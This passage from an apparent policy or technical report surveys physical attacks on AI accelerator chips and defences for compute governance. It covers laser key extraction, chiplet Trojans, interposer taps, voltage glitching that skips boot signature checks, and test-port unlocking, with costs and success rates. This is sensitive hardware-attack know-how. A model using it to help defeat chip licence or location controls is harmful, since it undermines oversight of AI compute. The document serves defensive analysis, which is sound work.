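The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or. Someone who can observe only *d* of the *d* + 1 shares learns nothing, but a snapshot captures all of them. On the Cyclone IV, the team read all 640 key register bits of a five-share design without errors in 108 minutes, which comes to $540 of rented time. Assuming they did not know which registers held the key, they also took snapshots of a two-share design over 12 consecutive clock cycles, which took 24 hours. A program that solves logical constraints then found the key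 in under two hours.

The prices weaken Ansari's argument that laboratory attacks do not scale, although it still holds for editing circuits one by one. Reading a key whose location is known might cost a few hundred dollars per device, while a GPU costs tens of thousands. A smuggler could afford the attack if a specialist had already developed it. Model weights would take much longer to read. Each image of the microcontroller's 1,024 bytes took 13 minutes, and at that rate a single gigabyte would take about 25 years.

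The experimental conditions also favoured the attacker. In the 2020 study, the team thinned the silicon to about 25 micrometres, left the smoothing capacitors off the circuit board, and supplied a clock that they could stop at will. An accelerator generates its clocks internally, and its package contains many capacitors that damp the supply oscillation this attack needs. It also heats up quickly without its cooler, although an attacker can leave most of it idle. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that physical attacks on language-model systems have mostly, if not entirely, concerned regular single-chip processors, but it calls attacks on systems built from chiplets "equally realistic".

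### Is a 5-nanometre memory cell too small to see?

All of the chips in these experiments are much older than the H100 and B200, which come from TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes. A microscope cannot separate two points closer than about

d = 0.61 λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For the 2020 study's best lens, with an aperture of 0.71 and light at 1,300 nanometres, this gives 1.1 micrometres, which matches the resolution of about 1 micrometre that the researchers report. Laboratories can do better with a solid immersion lens, a small dome pressed against the silicon so that the light never passes through air. This raises the aperture to about 3. At 1,064 nanometres the formula then gives 0.22 micrometres.

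TSMC's densest memory cell at 5 nanometres has an area of 0.021 square micrometres, so a laser spot 0.22 micrometres across covers nearly two cells. The key cells on the 20-nanometre FPGA measured 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, more than 400 times the area. On these numbers, a dense 5-nanometre memory looks safe from being read cell by cell.

Krachenfels and colleagues (2020) argue that comparing the process node with the resolution is misleading. They cite an earlier attack that extracted the bitstream, the file that configures the chip, from a 28-nanometre FPGA. An attacker only needs to see a difference between the images of a 0 and a 1, not individual transistors. Cells also don't shrink in proportion to the nanometre figure in the process name. The key cells on the 20-nanometre FPGA, which designers made large to limit leakage current, are larger than those on the 180-nanometre microcontroller.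 A register made of ordinary logic gates typically has more than 20 transistors where a memory cell has six, so a key in registers is an easier target than one in dense memory. Memory cells have also nearly stopped shrinking, and TSMC's 3-nanometre cells are about as large as its 5-nanometre ones.

Shorter wavelengths also improve resolution. At 600 nanometres and the same aperture, the limit would be 0.12 micrometres. Silicon absorbs visible light, so the attacker would first have to grind the die down to a few micrometres without breaking it. Electron beams resolve far finer detail than light, but they also require removing silicon.

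These replies show that the resolution limit does not prove a chip is safe, but they do not show that the attack works at 5 nanometres. When several cells share one laser spot, their signals mix, and the idea that neural networks could separate them is only a supposition in the 2021 study. The smallest cell read in that study was 2.5 by 1.9 micrometres, larger than the laser spot. Failure analysts have optically probed 10-nanometre chips, but they can repeat a known test pattern as often as they like. This evidence suggests that a well-equipped state laboratory could probably recover a key from registers on a current accelerator after a long effort, but that bulk reading of dense memory is unlikely. A designer could make key recovery harder by storing the key in the smallest cells available and clearing it immediately after use.

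### Power wiring on the other side

Newer processes may block optical attacks through the back of the die as a side effect. In a conventional die, the power lines share the front with the signal wires. Backside power delivery moves the power lines to the other side of the transistors, which shortens the power path and frees space for signals. According to Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025), the dense metal there blocks infrared light and makes ion-beam edits harder, so failure analysts lose the access they have relied on.

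Intel already uses backside power delivery in its 18A process, Samsung plans to use it at 2 nanometres, and TSMC will introduce it with its 1.6-nanometre process, according to *Backside power delivery creates fab tool thermal dissipation barriers* (2026), a summary of a trade-press article. The H100 and B200 do not have it.

Backside power delivery changes which side of the die faces the attacker. To build the power network, the manufacturer bonds the finished front of the wafer to a carrier wafer and grinds away almost all of the original silicon. The power side then normally faces the package substrate, and the carrier and signal wiring face the cooler. Because the transistors sit between the power and signal wiring, light from above passes through the carrier but stops at the signal wires before reaching the transistors.

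This protects well against the laser techniques, which all need a clear path to the transistors. It could make an older kind of attack easier, because an attacker who removes the carrier reaches the upper signal wires first and can contact them with a fine needle or an ion beam. Smart-card makers had the same problem with dies mounted face up, and they cover those dies with a wire mesh that detects cuts. An accelerator designer could put such a mesh in the top metal layers, but it would leave less space for signals.

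Nobody appears to have published an attack on a chip with backside power, or a defence designed for one. The industry is working to regain its own ability to see inside these chips. Electronics360 describes dedicated test access points, power domains that engineers can switch from external pins, and heat imaging that works through the metal. Each also helps an attacker if it stays active in finished products.

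### Coatings and sensors for the back

For dies without backside power, the simplest defence is to block or scatter the light. A manufacturer could apply an opaque layer, or etch tiny pyramids into the silicon, which in simulations distort the reflected light enough to make optical probing impractical. Neither needs power. But an attacker can polish a passive layer away, as both Krachenfels's and Tajik's groups point out, and the chip does not react. Polishing adds hours of work to the attack and some risk of cracking the die.

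An active coating is better because the chip checks that the layer is still there. In one design, transistors emit light towards the coating and detectors on the same die measure the reflected light. Another design would bury a winding copper track in the back of the die. The copper blocks the laser, and polishing or milling breaks the track. These designs need extra manufacturing steps. In 2021 Krachenfels and colleagues knew of no active coating ready for mass production, and Mosavirik and Tajik later found no countermeasure of any kind on sale.

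Mosavirik and Tajik try to detect when a cooler has been removed, using circuits that fit on existing chips. A heat sink's metal lies close enough to the power wiring to affect its impedance, the resistance it offers to currents of different frequencies. Their sensor draws current from the supply at a series of frequencies, measures the voltage drop at each, and compares the result with a profile recorded when the device was new. They tested it on a 16-nanometre AMD chip, removing the fan and heat sink step by step at various temperatures. The method is attractive because it needs no new material, but it has two weaknesses in a data centre. Technicians also remove coolers for maintenance, so many of its alarms would be false. The sensor also works only while the chip has power, so an attacker can remove the cooler while the chip is off. The check would therefore have to run at every start,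 before the chip loads any key.

Other defences detect the laser itself. *Laser Voltage Probing Attack Detection via Leakage Shift Monitoring Without Dedicated Sensors* (Alioto, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-nanometre test chip that detects optical probing from shifts in leakage current. Its signal was more than six standard deviations from the decision threshold, and the protection took 4.35 per cent extra area. That overhead would be large across a whole accelerator die but very small if the protection covered only the security processor.

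Krachenfels and colleagues (2020) suggest temperature sensors to detect the laser's heat and internal voltage regulators to keep an attacker from modulating the supply. The sensors must not depend on the main clock, because the attacker stops it. *Chypnosis* (2025) describes a related attack, in which a rapid drop in supply voltage can freeze the chip while its memory cells keep their data. Established clock and voltage sensors miss it. The paper also presents an improved clock detector that withstood the attack.

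The need to power sensors is less of a weakness in an accelerator that keeps its key in fuses than in the 20-nanometre FPGA. The thermal attack on that FPGA worked with the main supply off because a battery kept the key in memory, and sensors on the main supply would have been off too. The accelerator's memory cells hold nothing when it is off, so an attacker who wants to image the key there must switch on the device, which also switches on the sensors. The remaining attack on the unpowered chip is to read the fuses themselves destructively, which powered sensors cannot stop.

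### Ten thousand locks instead of one

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator die, so that it has no single sensitive spot of the kind sensors try to protect. Each block controls a simple but necessary function, such as an adder or a switch that routes data, and stops it unless the block has recently received a valid licence.

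A block's allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and sends it out, and the licensing authority signs that number with a private key kept off the chip. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. The random number is different every time, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion.

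Reading the blocks optically gains an attacker nothing, because they store no secret. Laser faults are of little use because a pulse might set one block's allowance to a large number, but the change disappears when the power goes off, and thousands of other blocks would be unaffected. Permanent edits would survive a loss of power, but Petrie argues that features below 7 nanometres are too fine for common gallium ion beams to resolve, and that placing the security transistors right beside the logic they control makes each edit likely to break something useful.

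The number of edits supports Petrie's case better than their fineness does, because laboratories also have helium and neon beams, which are sharper than gallium, and an edit can target a wider wire higher in the stack. Suppose an attacker had to disable 5,000 blocks at ten minutes each. One chip would occupy an ion-beam machine for about 35 days. If each edit had only a 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the chip, fewer than 1 in 100 chips would survive all 5,000 (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). Petrie aims to stop the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, and at that scale the argument is strong even if these assumptions overstate the attacker's difficulty several times over.

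An attacker would therefore look for something that all the blocks share. Stealing the licensing authority's private key could unlock every chip, so Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign. A flaw in the random number generator or the signature check would repeat in every copy of the circuit, so he proposes mixing several block designs. Disturbing the whole chip's power supply could also affect all the blocks at once, and for this he proposes random timing and detector circuits. An attacker could also exploit the chip's tolerance for defects. Nvidia already sells GPUs with some faulty cores switched off, so an attacker could unlock one region and abandon the rest, though this would reduce computing power roughly in proportion to the work saved.

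Nobody has built such a chip, and the accelerator's designer would have to agree to it. A design error in the blocks could stop legitimate work. Each round of licensing also sends about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data out of the chip, which the operator of an isolated data centre may not want.

The off-switch restricts a chip's future use but gives a regulator no evidence of its past use. Petrie suggests that the blocks could later sign a shared log of the computations they have allowed. Each of the thousands of blocks would then need its own private key, which would again give an attacker secrets to read with a laser microscope.

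## Can one chiplet trust another in the same package?

A tamper boundary around the package keeps outsiders away from the parts inside, but it doesn't protect those parts from a malicious chip in the same package. Nvidia designs the B200's compute dies and TSMC manufactures them, while the HBM stacks come from separate memory makers.

An attacker could compromise the inside of a package in three ways. A vendor could hide a malicious circuit, known as a hardware Trojan, in a chiplet it supplies. Someone could replace a genuine die after assembly. Or someone could alter the interposer so that it copies or reroutes traffic between genuine dies.

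### How a die-to-die link works

A die-to-die link is a bundle of short wires that joins two dies, usually through the interposer. When the package powers on, the circuits at both ends exchange test patterns, adjust the timing and switch to spare wires where they find faults. This process shows that the die at the other end is electrically compatible, but does not identify it.

Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open standard for such links. AMD, Intel, Nvidia and TSMC are among the leaders of the UCIe Consortium, which has more than 150 members. A UCIe link has three layers. The physical layer moves the bits, an adapter finds transmission errors and resends damaged data, and the protocol layer defines what the data mean. The protocol layer can carry PCIe, CXL (Compute Express Link, which lets processors and accelerators share memory) or, according to slides from the UCIe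 Consortium (2025), any other protocol in "raw mode".

The sideband, a slow extra channel, handles setup and management. *UCIe 2.0 Specification*, by consortium chair Das Sharma, describes a version that needs four bumps and carries 800 megabits a second in each direction.

The adapter's error check protects only against noise. It uses no secret, so an attacker who changes the data can compute a matching checksum. UCIe omits this check for dies joined by hybrid bonding. Das Sharma explains that these connections are so close together that the link circuits must shrink to little more than inverters. The close spacing can raise bandwidth from 1.35 to as much as 300 terabytes a second per square millimetre, and encryption circuits would have to keep up with that rate.

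Current accelerators mostly use proprietary links because one company designs both ends. Nvidia rates the link between the B200's two compute dies at 10 terabytes a second, and AMD joins the dies of its MI300 with its own Infinity Fabric. HBM has a separate industry standard. An HBM stack can report a serial number through its test port, but a counterfeit could report the same number.

### What UCIe authenticates and what it encrypts

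Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues note in *ToSHI* that the first version of UCIe had no security methods of its own and relied on those developed for PCIe and CXL. The IEEE Electronics Packaging Society's *Security Initiative Update* names the two main protocols a designer could borrow. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) lets one chiplet check another's identity. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts a link and detects altered messages. A link in raw mode gets neither protocol automatically.

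UCIe 2.0 added an optional management network that connects the chiplets. One element, the management director, is the network's root of trust, which the other elements rely on without checking. The network also carries test and debug data. Das Sharma points out that engineers cannot plug a logic analyser into a package, so the network can instead send an inner chiplet's debug signals to the package's PCIe pins. Like the HBM test port, this route would help an attacker if it stayed open.

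According to the UCIe Consortium's *Specifications*, a later change notice defines a standard set of lifecycle states, from manufacturing to end of life, and a standard way to control each chiplet's test and debug ports. It also introduces Trusted Reporting of Chiplet State, which lets a "Security Director" verify a chiplet's state with a shared secret key when the package starts and while it runs.

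UCIe 4.0 includes this reporting and protects management messages against alteration. It came out in 2026, a year after version 3.0, according to ServerNews' *2,5 Тбайт/с на 1 мм*. The consortium's feature lists don't include encryption of the main data path, so a designer who wants it must still get it from the protocol running over UCIe.

Few products are known to use any of this. The UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023) sketches, as a model for designers, an accelerator chiplet whose management unit authenticates firmware and supports SPDM. R&D World's *The Semiconductor Roadmap* (2026) says that Nvidia has adopted UCIe for custom silicon, which could put other companies' chiplets beside Nvidia's. No public document appears to show that the dies in the H100, B200 or MI300 authenticate one another or encrypt the links between them.

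There is some basis for trust between chiplets in the same package. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) observe in *2.5D Root of Trust* that one vendor designs nearly all the chiplets in a typical 2.5D system today and a second vendor manufactures them. In an accelerator, the main exception is HBM, which also carries the most valuable traffic.

### A chiplet that is hostile from the start

*Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* (Shayan, Basu and Karri, 2020) lists several ways for a Trojan to enter a chiplet. A rogue employee of the chiplet vendor or foundry could add it, or it could arrive in a ready-made circuit block that several vendors buy from the same supplier. The paper proposes buying chiplets with the same function from different sources and comparing the results, since two unrelated suppliers are unlikely to insert the same Trojan.

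Duplicating the compute dies and comparing their outputs suits an accelerator badly, because it would halve the useful work per package and would miss a chiplet that computes correctly while copying data. Authentication does not help either, because a chiplet that comes from its vendor with a Trojan also has that vendor's genuine key.

The base die, at the bottom of an HBM stack, would be the most useful place for an attacker to put a Trojan, since model weights apparently pass through it as plaintext. Getting the data out would be harder, because the base die's signal wires lead only to the compute die and the test port. A Trojan can also leak data by varying its power draw, which someone with access to the circuit board could measure. That would be fast enough to leak a key but far too slow for the weights of a large model.

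A hostile chiplet might also spy on a neighbour it has no wires to. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who uses a chiplet's external communication antenna as a sensor. Their evidence comes from simulating a small circuit in an old 130-nanometre process. The circuit combines an 8-bit input *x* with an 8-bit key *k* and looks up the result in the S-box, a fixed table used in AES encryption. They simulated its supply current for all 256 inputs, then calculated what a second chip, facing the first across a 20-micrometre air gap, would pick up from a power line one millimetre long.

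The attacker tries all 256 possible keys. For each guess *k\**, the attacker computes the value the circuit would have produced,

v = SBox(x ⊕ k\*)

and counts the ones in *v*, because more ones usually mean more current. The correct guess should fit the recorded signals best. One simulated probe, a metal plate 50 micrometres square, responded mainly to changes in the current, so the researchers added up successive samples to recover the original shape. The correct key then stood out clearly. With the other probe, a wire running alongside the power line, the key was visible only at the very end of the signal, when the S-box output switched.

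The result is far from an attack on a GPU. The researchers used simplified wiring and left out the capacitors that normally smooth a chip's supply. They conclude only that a signal can leak from the supply line, and they advise caution about its strength. Their two chips face each other, an arrangement closer to a stack than to the side-by-side compute dies of a B200, and a GPU has billions of other transistors switching at the same time. The spying chiplet also needs an analogue receiver, which an HBM stack has no obvious reason to contain. The shared power supply is a more plausible route, since earlier experiments cited by Di Natale and colleagues used it to observe one chip from another on the same circuit board.

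### Checking an HBM stack at power-on

Replacing a die after assembly is about as hard as tapping HBM. An attacker who succeeded could install a memory stack whose contents can be read from outside. If the package contained a monitoring chiplet under the memory, as Petrie proposes, the attacker might also want to replace the monitor. Authentication is well suited to detecting such replacements.

No public accelerator is known to authenticate its memory, but UCIe's chiplet reporting suggests how it could work. Suppose the memory maker writes a different random key *K* into fuses in each base die. When the package is complete, the factory gives the compute die an encrypted record of the key for each of its eight stacks. At every start, the compute die then checks each stack:

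1. The compute die generates a new random number *N* and sends it to the base die.
2. The base die computes a tag, R = HMAC(K, N ‖ ID ‖ S). Here *ID* is its serial number, *S* describes its state, including whether its test port is locked, and ‖ means that the values are joined end to end. HMAC is a standard function that nobody can compute correctly without the key.
3. The base die returns *ID*, *S* and *R*.
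4. The compute die looks up the key for that stack, computes the tag itself and compares. If the tags match and the state is acceptable, it starts using the memory. Otherwise it refuses to load any secrets.

Sending a 256-bit number and a 256-bit tag over an 800-megabit-per-second channel takes less than a microsecond, so the check would not noticeably delay startup.

| What happened to the package | Tag from the base die | Result |
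|---|---|---|
| An attacker fitted a genuine HBM stack from another B200 | Made with a different key | Rejected |
| An attacker fitted a counterfeit that replays a recorded tag | Made for an old random number | Rejected |
| An attacker unlocked the test port | Correct, but the state shows an open port | Rejected |
| An attacker kept the base die and replaced the memory dies above it | Correct | Accepted |
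| The memory maker built a Trojan into the base die | Correct | Accepted |
| An altered interposer copies every data line to a hidden receiver | Correct | Accepted |

The check does not detect the tap because the genuine base die is still present and holds its key. The altered interposer passes the random number and the tag along unchanged, then copies the plaintext that follows.

To close this gap, the check must be linked to the data. Both dies could derive a temporary key from the same secret, for example K′ = HMAC(K, "session" ‖ N), and use it to encrypt and authenticate everything they exchange. The tap would then record only ciphertext, and data altered by the interposer would fail verification. The encryption would have to handle several terabytes a second.

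An attacker could also read the fused key from a powered base die with a laser microscope and build a counterfeit that passes authentication, though only for that one package. The memory maker would also have to add the fuses and the HMAC circuit. HBM4 makes this easier because its base die can be made in a logic process, which suits such circuits better than a memory process. SK Hynix, for example, has TSMC make its HBM4 base die this way.

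The scheme also assumes that the compute die doing the check has not been compromised. *AuthenTree* (2025) removes this dependence by spreading the check over several chiplets with multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs to one another. In hardware evaluations on five chiplet designs, it took as little as 0.48 per cent extra area and less than a microsecond. The benefit would be smaller in a B200, because its two compute dies share one design and therefore any flaw in it.

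### Detecting a change through the power supply

An altered interposer might be detectable by its electrical effects. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) extends the impedance sensing that Mosavirik and Tajik use to detect a missing cooler. The dies in a package share a power delivery network, so a trusted die can look for changes in its neighbours and in the interposer.

For each check, the trusted die randomly picks which of its circuits draw current, which of its sensors record the voltage, and which frequencies to use. Each combination gives a different signature, so an attacker cannot replay an old one. The neighbouring die does not have to cooperate or even be active.

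The researchers tested this on an AMD Virtex UltraScale+ VU37P, an FPGA with three logic dies and 8 gigabytes of HBM in one package. They placed 32 measuring blocks on the first die and made four kinds of change elsewhere:

- They loaded three different designs onto the neighbouring die: an encryption circuit, a signal-processing circuit and a small neural network.
- They changed the number of interposer wires in use between the first two dies from 129 to 133.
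- They rerouted a design on the third and farthest die without changing its function.
- They added a Trojan to an encryption circuit on the second die. This Trojan leaks the key through the circuit's power draw.

They took 1,000 measurements of each version in the interposer test and 500 in the others, and compared the averages mainly with a statistic called *t*:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

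Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the averages of the two sets, *s₁* and *s₂* their standard deviations, and *n* the number of measurements in each. The researchers treated an absolute value above 4.5 as a real difference. They report that the method detected the Trojan and the interposer change, while a comparison of two recordings of the same Trojan-free design stayed below the threshold.

These results are encouraging, but the team made every change by reprogramming the FPGA, without physically altering the hardware. In the interposer test, both versions had the same wires and differed only in how they used them. A real tap might add a much smaller load. The researchers did not replace a die, alter the HBM, or report results at different temperatures or from a second device.

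Temperature could be the hardest of these. With 500 measurements per set, *t* reaches 4.5 when the averages differ by only about 0.28 standard deviations (4.5 × √(2/500)). A test that sensitive may also react to a slightly warmer package or to ageing. The memory is another difficulty because HBM stacks have their own supply voltages and may barely affect a signature measured on the compute die's supply.

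The method also cannot detect changes made to the interposer before the manufacturer recorded the reference signature, because those changes are part of the reference. Monfared and colleagues add that the same measurements could help an attacker spy on a neighbouring die, so whoever controls the sensors has to be trustworthy.

Measuring signal delay might work better against a tap. Monfared and colleagues cite earlier work that uses the time signals take to cross the interposer as a fingerprint, but they note that this requires direct wires between the two dies. The compute die and its HBM have such wires, and a tap on one of them would add electrical load and probably slow its signal.

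### The interposer as the root of trust

A designer could use the interposer to check everything else in the package, instead of checking the interposer itself. This requires an active interposer, which contains transistors as well as the wiring found in an ordinary, or passive, one. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) puts the security circuits in an active interposer and treats every chiplet on top of it as potentially malicious. The economic argument is that a trusted factory can make the interposer in an older, cheaper process while the fast chiplets come from any factory.

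In one design, all traffic between chiplets must pass through the interposer, which lets a chiplet see only the messages addressed to it. The interposer also assigns each chiplet's identity by its physical position, so a chiplet cannot pretend to be another. Monitors check each memory request against a list of permitted addresses and block requests for any other address. Researchers demonstrated this with simulations and a physical layout of a system of 64 small ARM processor cores.

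The 2026 survey by Williams and colleagues also describes a defence for cache coherence, which keeps different processors' copies of the same data consistent. In the attack, a Trojan requests exclusive ownership of a piece of memory, intercepts the confirmations from other processors and writes false data to main memory. Each message looks legal, so the interposer checks whether the sending chiplet is allowed to access that address. In a simulated 64-core system, these checks reduced performance by about 4 per cent on average.

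Moving the communication network and voltage regulators from the chiplets into the interposer also reduced total silicon area by 18.5 per cent. Total power was 3.2 per cent lower than in an unprotected design with a passive interposer. These figures come from design tools and are for general-purpose processors. The survey does not show that monitors made in an older manufacturing process could keep up with an accelerator's memory traffic, and it leaves secure boot and UCIe support to future work.

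Vashistha and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that an active interposer may itself be compromised if it is made or assembled in an untrusted place. Nabeel and colleagues' design requires trusted parties to design and make the interposer and to assemble the system, and their threat model excludes physical attacks by the end user. The end user is the main adversary in this report, so an active interposer could police the chiplets but would still need a tamper boundary around it.

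Vashistha and colleagues suggest putting the security logic in an FPGA, which can be part of an active interposer or a separate die. The factory would build the FPGA blank, and a trusted party would load the logic later, so the factory would not know which circuits to sabotage. The factory could still alter the wiring around the FPGA.

### Who handles the parts before the package is sealed

A seal preserves whatever is inside the package when it is applied, so the supply chain matters. Vashistha and colleagues distinguish between an untrusted interposer foundry alone and an untrusted foundry and assembler together. An honest assembler still has a chance to inspect the interposer before attaching the dies. TSMC usually fills both roles for frontier accelerators, so separating them would not be easy. A government that trusts TSMC may accept this, but a rival government that buys the same chips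 has little reason to.

An interposer is more practical to inspect than a compute die because its features are much coarser. Vashistha and colleagues note that a separate interposer layer makes a package's connections easier to trace than those of a single large chip. They warn that this helps reverse engineering, but it also helps inspection.

A regulator could buy packages at random from a production run, take them apart and compare the interposers with the approved design. If one in a hundred had been altered, a sample of 300 would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing them all. At roughly $30,000 per accelerator, the sample would cost about $9 million. That is affordable for a treaty covering hundreds of thousands of chips, but the sample would probably miss a handful of altered packages meant for one particular buyer.

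## What can be done through the power, clock and debug pins?

Even a perfectly sealed package made of trustworthy parts must connect to a circuit board that the attacker controls. The board supplies the package's power, reference clock and reset signal, and some of the connections are usually for testing.

Cryptography lets an accelerator encrypt what it sends to other accelerators and check the signature on its firmware before running it, but the accelerator can't authenticate its supply voltage this way. In *SoK*, a review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor point out that cryptography can protect a connection only if both ends can run it, which excludes power regulators and simple reset lines. They also explain that attackers prefer the board to the chip because the board's features are a hundred to a million times larger, so the tools are cheaper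 and easier to use.

### How a dip in voltage skips a check

A processor works in steps set by a clock. At each tick, its registers capture the values that the logic has computed since the previous tick. A value is correct only if it arrives in time:

t_logic + t_setup ≤ T

Here *T* is the time between ticks, *t_logic* is the time a signal needs to pass through the logic, and *t_setup* is the short time the value must hold steady before the tick. An attacker can break this condition by disturbing the clock so that a tick comes early, which shortens *T*, or by lowering the supply voltage, which slows the transistors and lengthens *t_logic*. A common approximation for the second effect is

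t_logic ∝ V / (V − V_T)^1.3

where *V* is the supply voltage and *V_T* the voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct. If *V_T* is 0.3 volts, a dip from 0.8 to 0.6 volts makes the logic about 46 per cent slower, probably more than the safety margin.

A register may then keep its old value or capture a wrong one, and the processor may skip an instruction. Boot code, which runs when a chip starts, typically checks the firmware's signature and jumps to an error routine if the signature is invalid. If the processor skips that jump, it starts the firmware anyway. The attacker can reset the chip and try again thousands of times, and the manufacturer cannot correct the earliest boot code because it is in permanent memory.

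Accelerators are harder to attack through the clock than through the power supply, because the circuit that multiplies their slow reference clock inside the chip also smooths out brief irregularities. However, the earliest boot code may run before that circuit has settled. Attackers can also use the reset pin. On Microsoft's Xbox 360, a 100-nanosecond pulse on this pin made the processor skip a signature check without fully resetting (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, 2021).

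### Security processors that gave way

The closest published case to a data-centre accelerator is an attack on AMD's Secure Processor, a small ARM core inside each Epyc server chip that manages encryption keys and signs attestations. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes the attack, which worked on three generations of Epyc with parts costing about $42. The core's boot code loads a public key from a memory chip on the motherboard and compares its hash, a short fingerprint, with a stored value. The researchers substituted their own key and lowered the voltage during the comparison to make the core accept it.

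Once the timing was tuned, between 0.13 and 0.20 per cent of attempts succeeded. Each attempt took about three seconds, and the reported average wait for a success was 13.5 minutes on the oldest generation and 46.5 minutes on the newest. The attack ran without supervision, and the equipment was small enough to fit inside a server case.

A successful attack let the team run its own code on the security processor and extract the secrets used to derive its signing keys. AMD had tied the newest keys to the firmware version so that an update would make a leaked key useless. But the team had the secret from which the chip derives the keys for all versions, so it could compute a valid key for any of them. A key from one Epyc chip bought for the purpose was enough to forge attestations for a machine elsewhere. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

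Bittner and colleagues attacked Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip that carmakers have used in driver-assistance and entertainment systems. Their automated search produced its first two successful faults after about eight hours. Once they had narrowed down the settings, the attack worked within ten seconds and usually within two. They obtained the complete boot code and the keys that protect the next stage of firmware. Nvidia reproduced the attack, confirmed that it also affected earlier chips, and said that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures.

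The most recent case is the Xbox One, which resisted public hardware attacks for more than a decade. Microsoft's engineers had treated every exposed pin as an attack surface, according to a talk that Harrison and colleagues cite. In 2026 the researcher Markus Gaasedelen defeated the console with two voltage dips during a single boot. The first disabled memory protection, and the second diverted a copying operation into data he controlled. The search for a working attack took roughly 100,000 to millions of reboots, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports that Microsoft cannot patch the flaw because it is in permanent boot code. The attack works only on the original model, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026).

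### Nothing public on data-centre GPUs

Nobody appears to have published a voltage or clock attack on the security processor of a data-centre GPU. This is weak evidence of safety, because few outsiders can study these processors. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced the system together from scattered disclosures and ran experiments through its only open-source component, the driver's kernel module. It offered informed speculation about the parts that these experiments could not reach.

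Most published fault attacks on AI hardware aim to disrupt its calculations. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues) describes research in which a disturbed clock made an AI system crash or give wrong answers. In the *Lightning* study, cited in *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025), researchers used a GPU's own voltage and frequency controls to cause faults in deep-learning calculations. These attacks matter to people who depend on the answers, but an owner who wants to escape a licence check has no reason to spoil their own training run.

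Finding the right glitch settings for a new chip is also becoming easier. *GlitchLab* (2026) automates the search on small embedded devices and does not require source code, debug access or an existing map of the target's faults. A GPU would be slower and more expensive to test, but only the first team to attack a GPU model has to do the search.

### Does 1,500 amperes protect a GPU?

A B200 that draws 1,200 watts at about 0.8 volts takes in some 1,500 amperes, spread over a large share of its solder balls. Capacitors on the board and in the package hold the voltage steady. To lower it, an attacker has to drain them:

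I = C × ΔV / Δt

If the capacitors total 5 millifarads (a rough assumption), lowering the voltage by 0.2 volts in one microsecond takes 1,000 amperes, far more than the small transistor used on the Tegra X2 could carry. The dip would also disturb billions of transistors at once, so it would more likely crash the chip than make it skip a single check.

The Tegra team made its voltage dips sharper by removing capacitors from the circuit board. A sealed package would help by keeping an attacker away from the capacitors inside it. However, the AMD attack used the voltage regulator to lower the voltage briefly, instead of draining the supply. It sent the commands through two wires connected to the regulator's command line. An accelerator's regulator can move far more current than an attacker's switch, though its speed would limit how short the dip could be.

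More importantly, the attacker may not need the main supply. On Epyc motherboards, a separate regulator feeds the part of the chip that contains the security processor. The Tegra X2's boot processor is also powered separately from the GPU and the main processor cores. Nvidia does not appear to have disclosed which supply feeds the security processor in the H100 or B200. If it is a small separate one, the main supply's 1,500 amperes offer no protection. The high current would better protect Petrie's scattered security blocks, which would presumably share the main supply with the logic they control.

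Voltage attacks are therefore a bigger threat at scale than ion-beam edits. Once an attack works on one chip of a model, each further chip takes some wiring and perhaps an hour's wait, so a smuggler could plausibly copy a key from every GPU in a shipment. An owner who wants to bypass a rule has to repeat the fault every time the chip starts, but can leave the equipment in place. Bittner and colleagues note that a group called Team Xecuter did this with an implant for the Nintendo Switch console.

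Nvidia says that software and firmware never see the fused key. If that remains true under attack, it would limit the damage. On AMD's chips, the researchers could not read the root key that protects the firmware either, but they ran their own code on the security processor and made the hardware decrypt with that key. An attacker who did the same on a GPU could have it sign false reports of what it had computed, but could not move the key to a computer in another country, so location checks would still work.

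### Test ports and their locks

Every large chip contains circuits for finding manufacturing defects. A scan chain links registers into a long line so that a tester can shift in a known pattern, run the logic for one clock cycle, and shift out the result. JTAG, a standard port with four or five pins, gives engineers access to scan chains and to a debugger that can pause a processor and read its memory. The test port on an HBM stack follows a related standard, IEEE 1500. These features conflict with secrecy because testing needs maximum control and visibility, while security needs to close off both, according to slides from the IEEE Electronics Packaging Society.

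Manufacturers usually lock test access by blowing fuses at the end of production. They often keep a way to reverse the lock so they can examine faulty parts that customers return, and the same slides list such an override. The slides also describe a weakness in IEEE 1687, a standard that divides test circuits into segments and opens each with a control bit. Attackers can find these bits by trial and error and unlock a segment.

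A fuse stores a bit that another circuit must read and act on correctly to block access to the test circuit, which stays physically connected. The Tegra X2 contained an undocumented factory bootloader that accepted any code without a signature. Only a check of the fuses blocked access to it, and the attack used the voltage dip to disturb that check.

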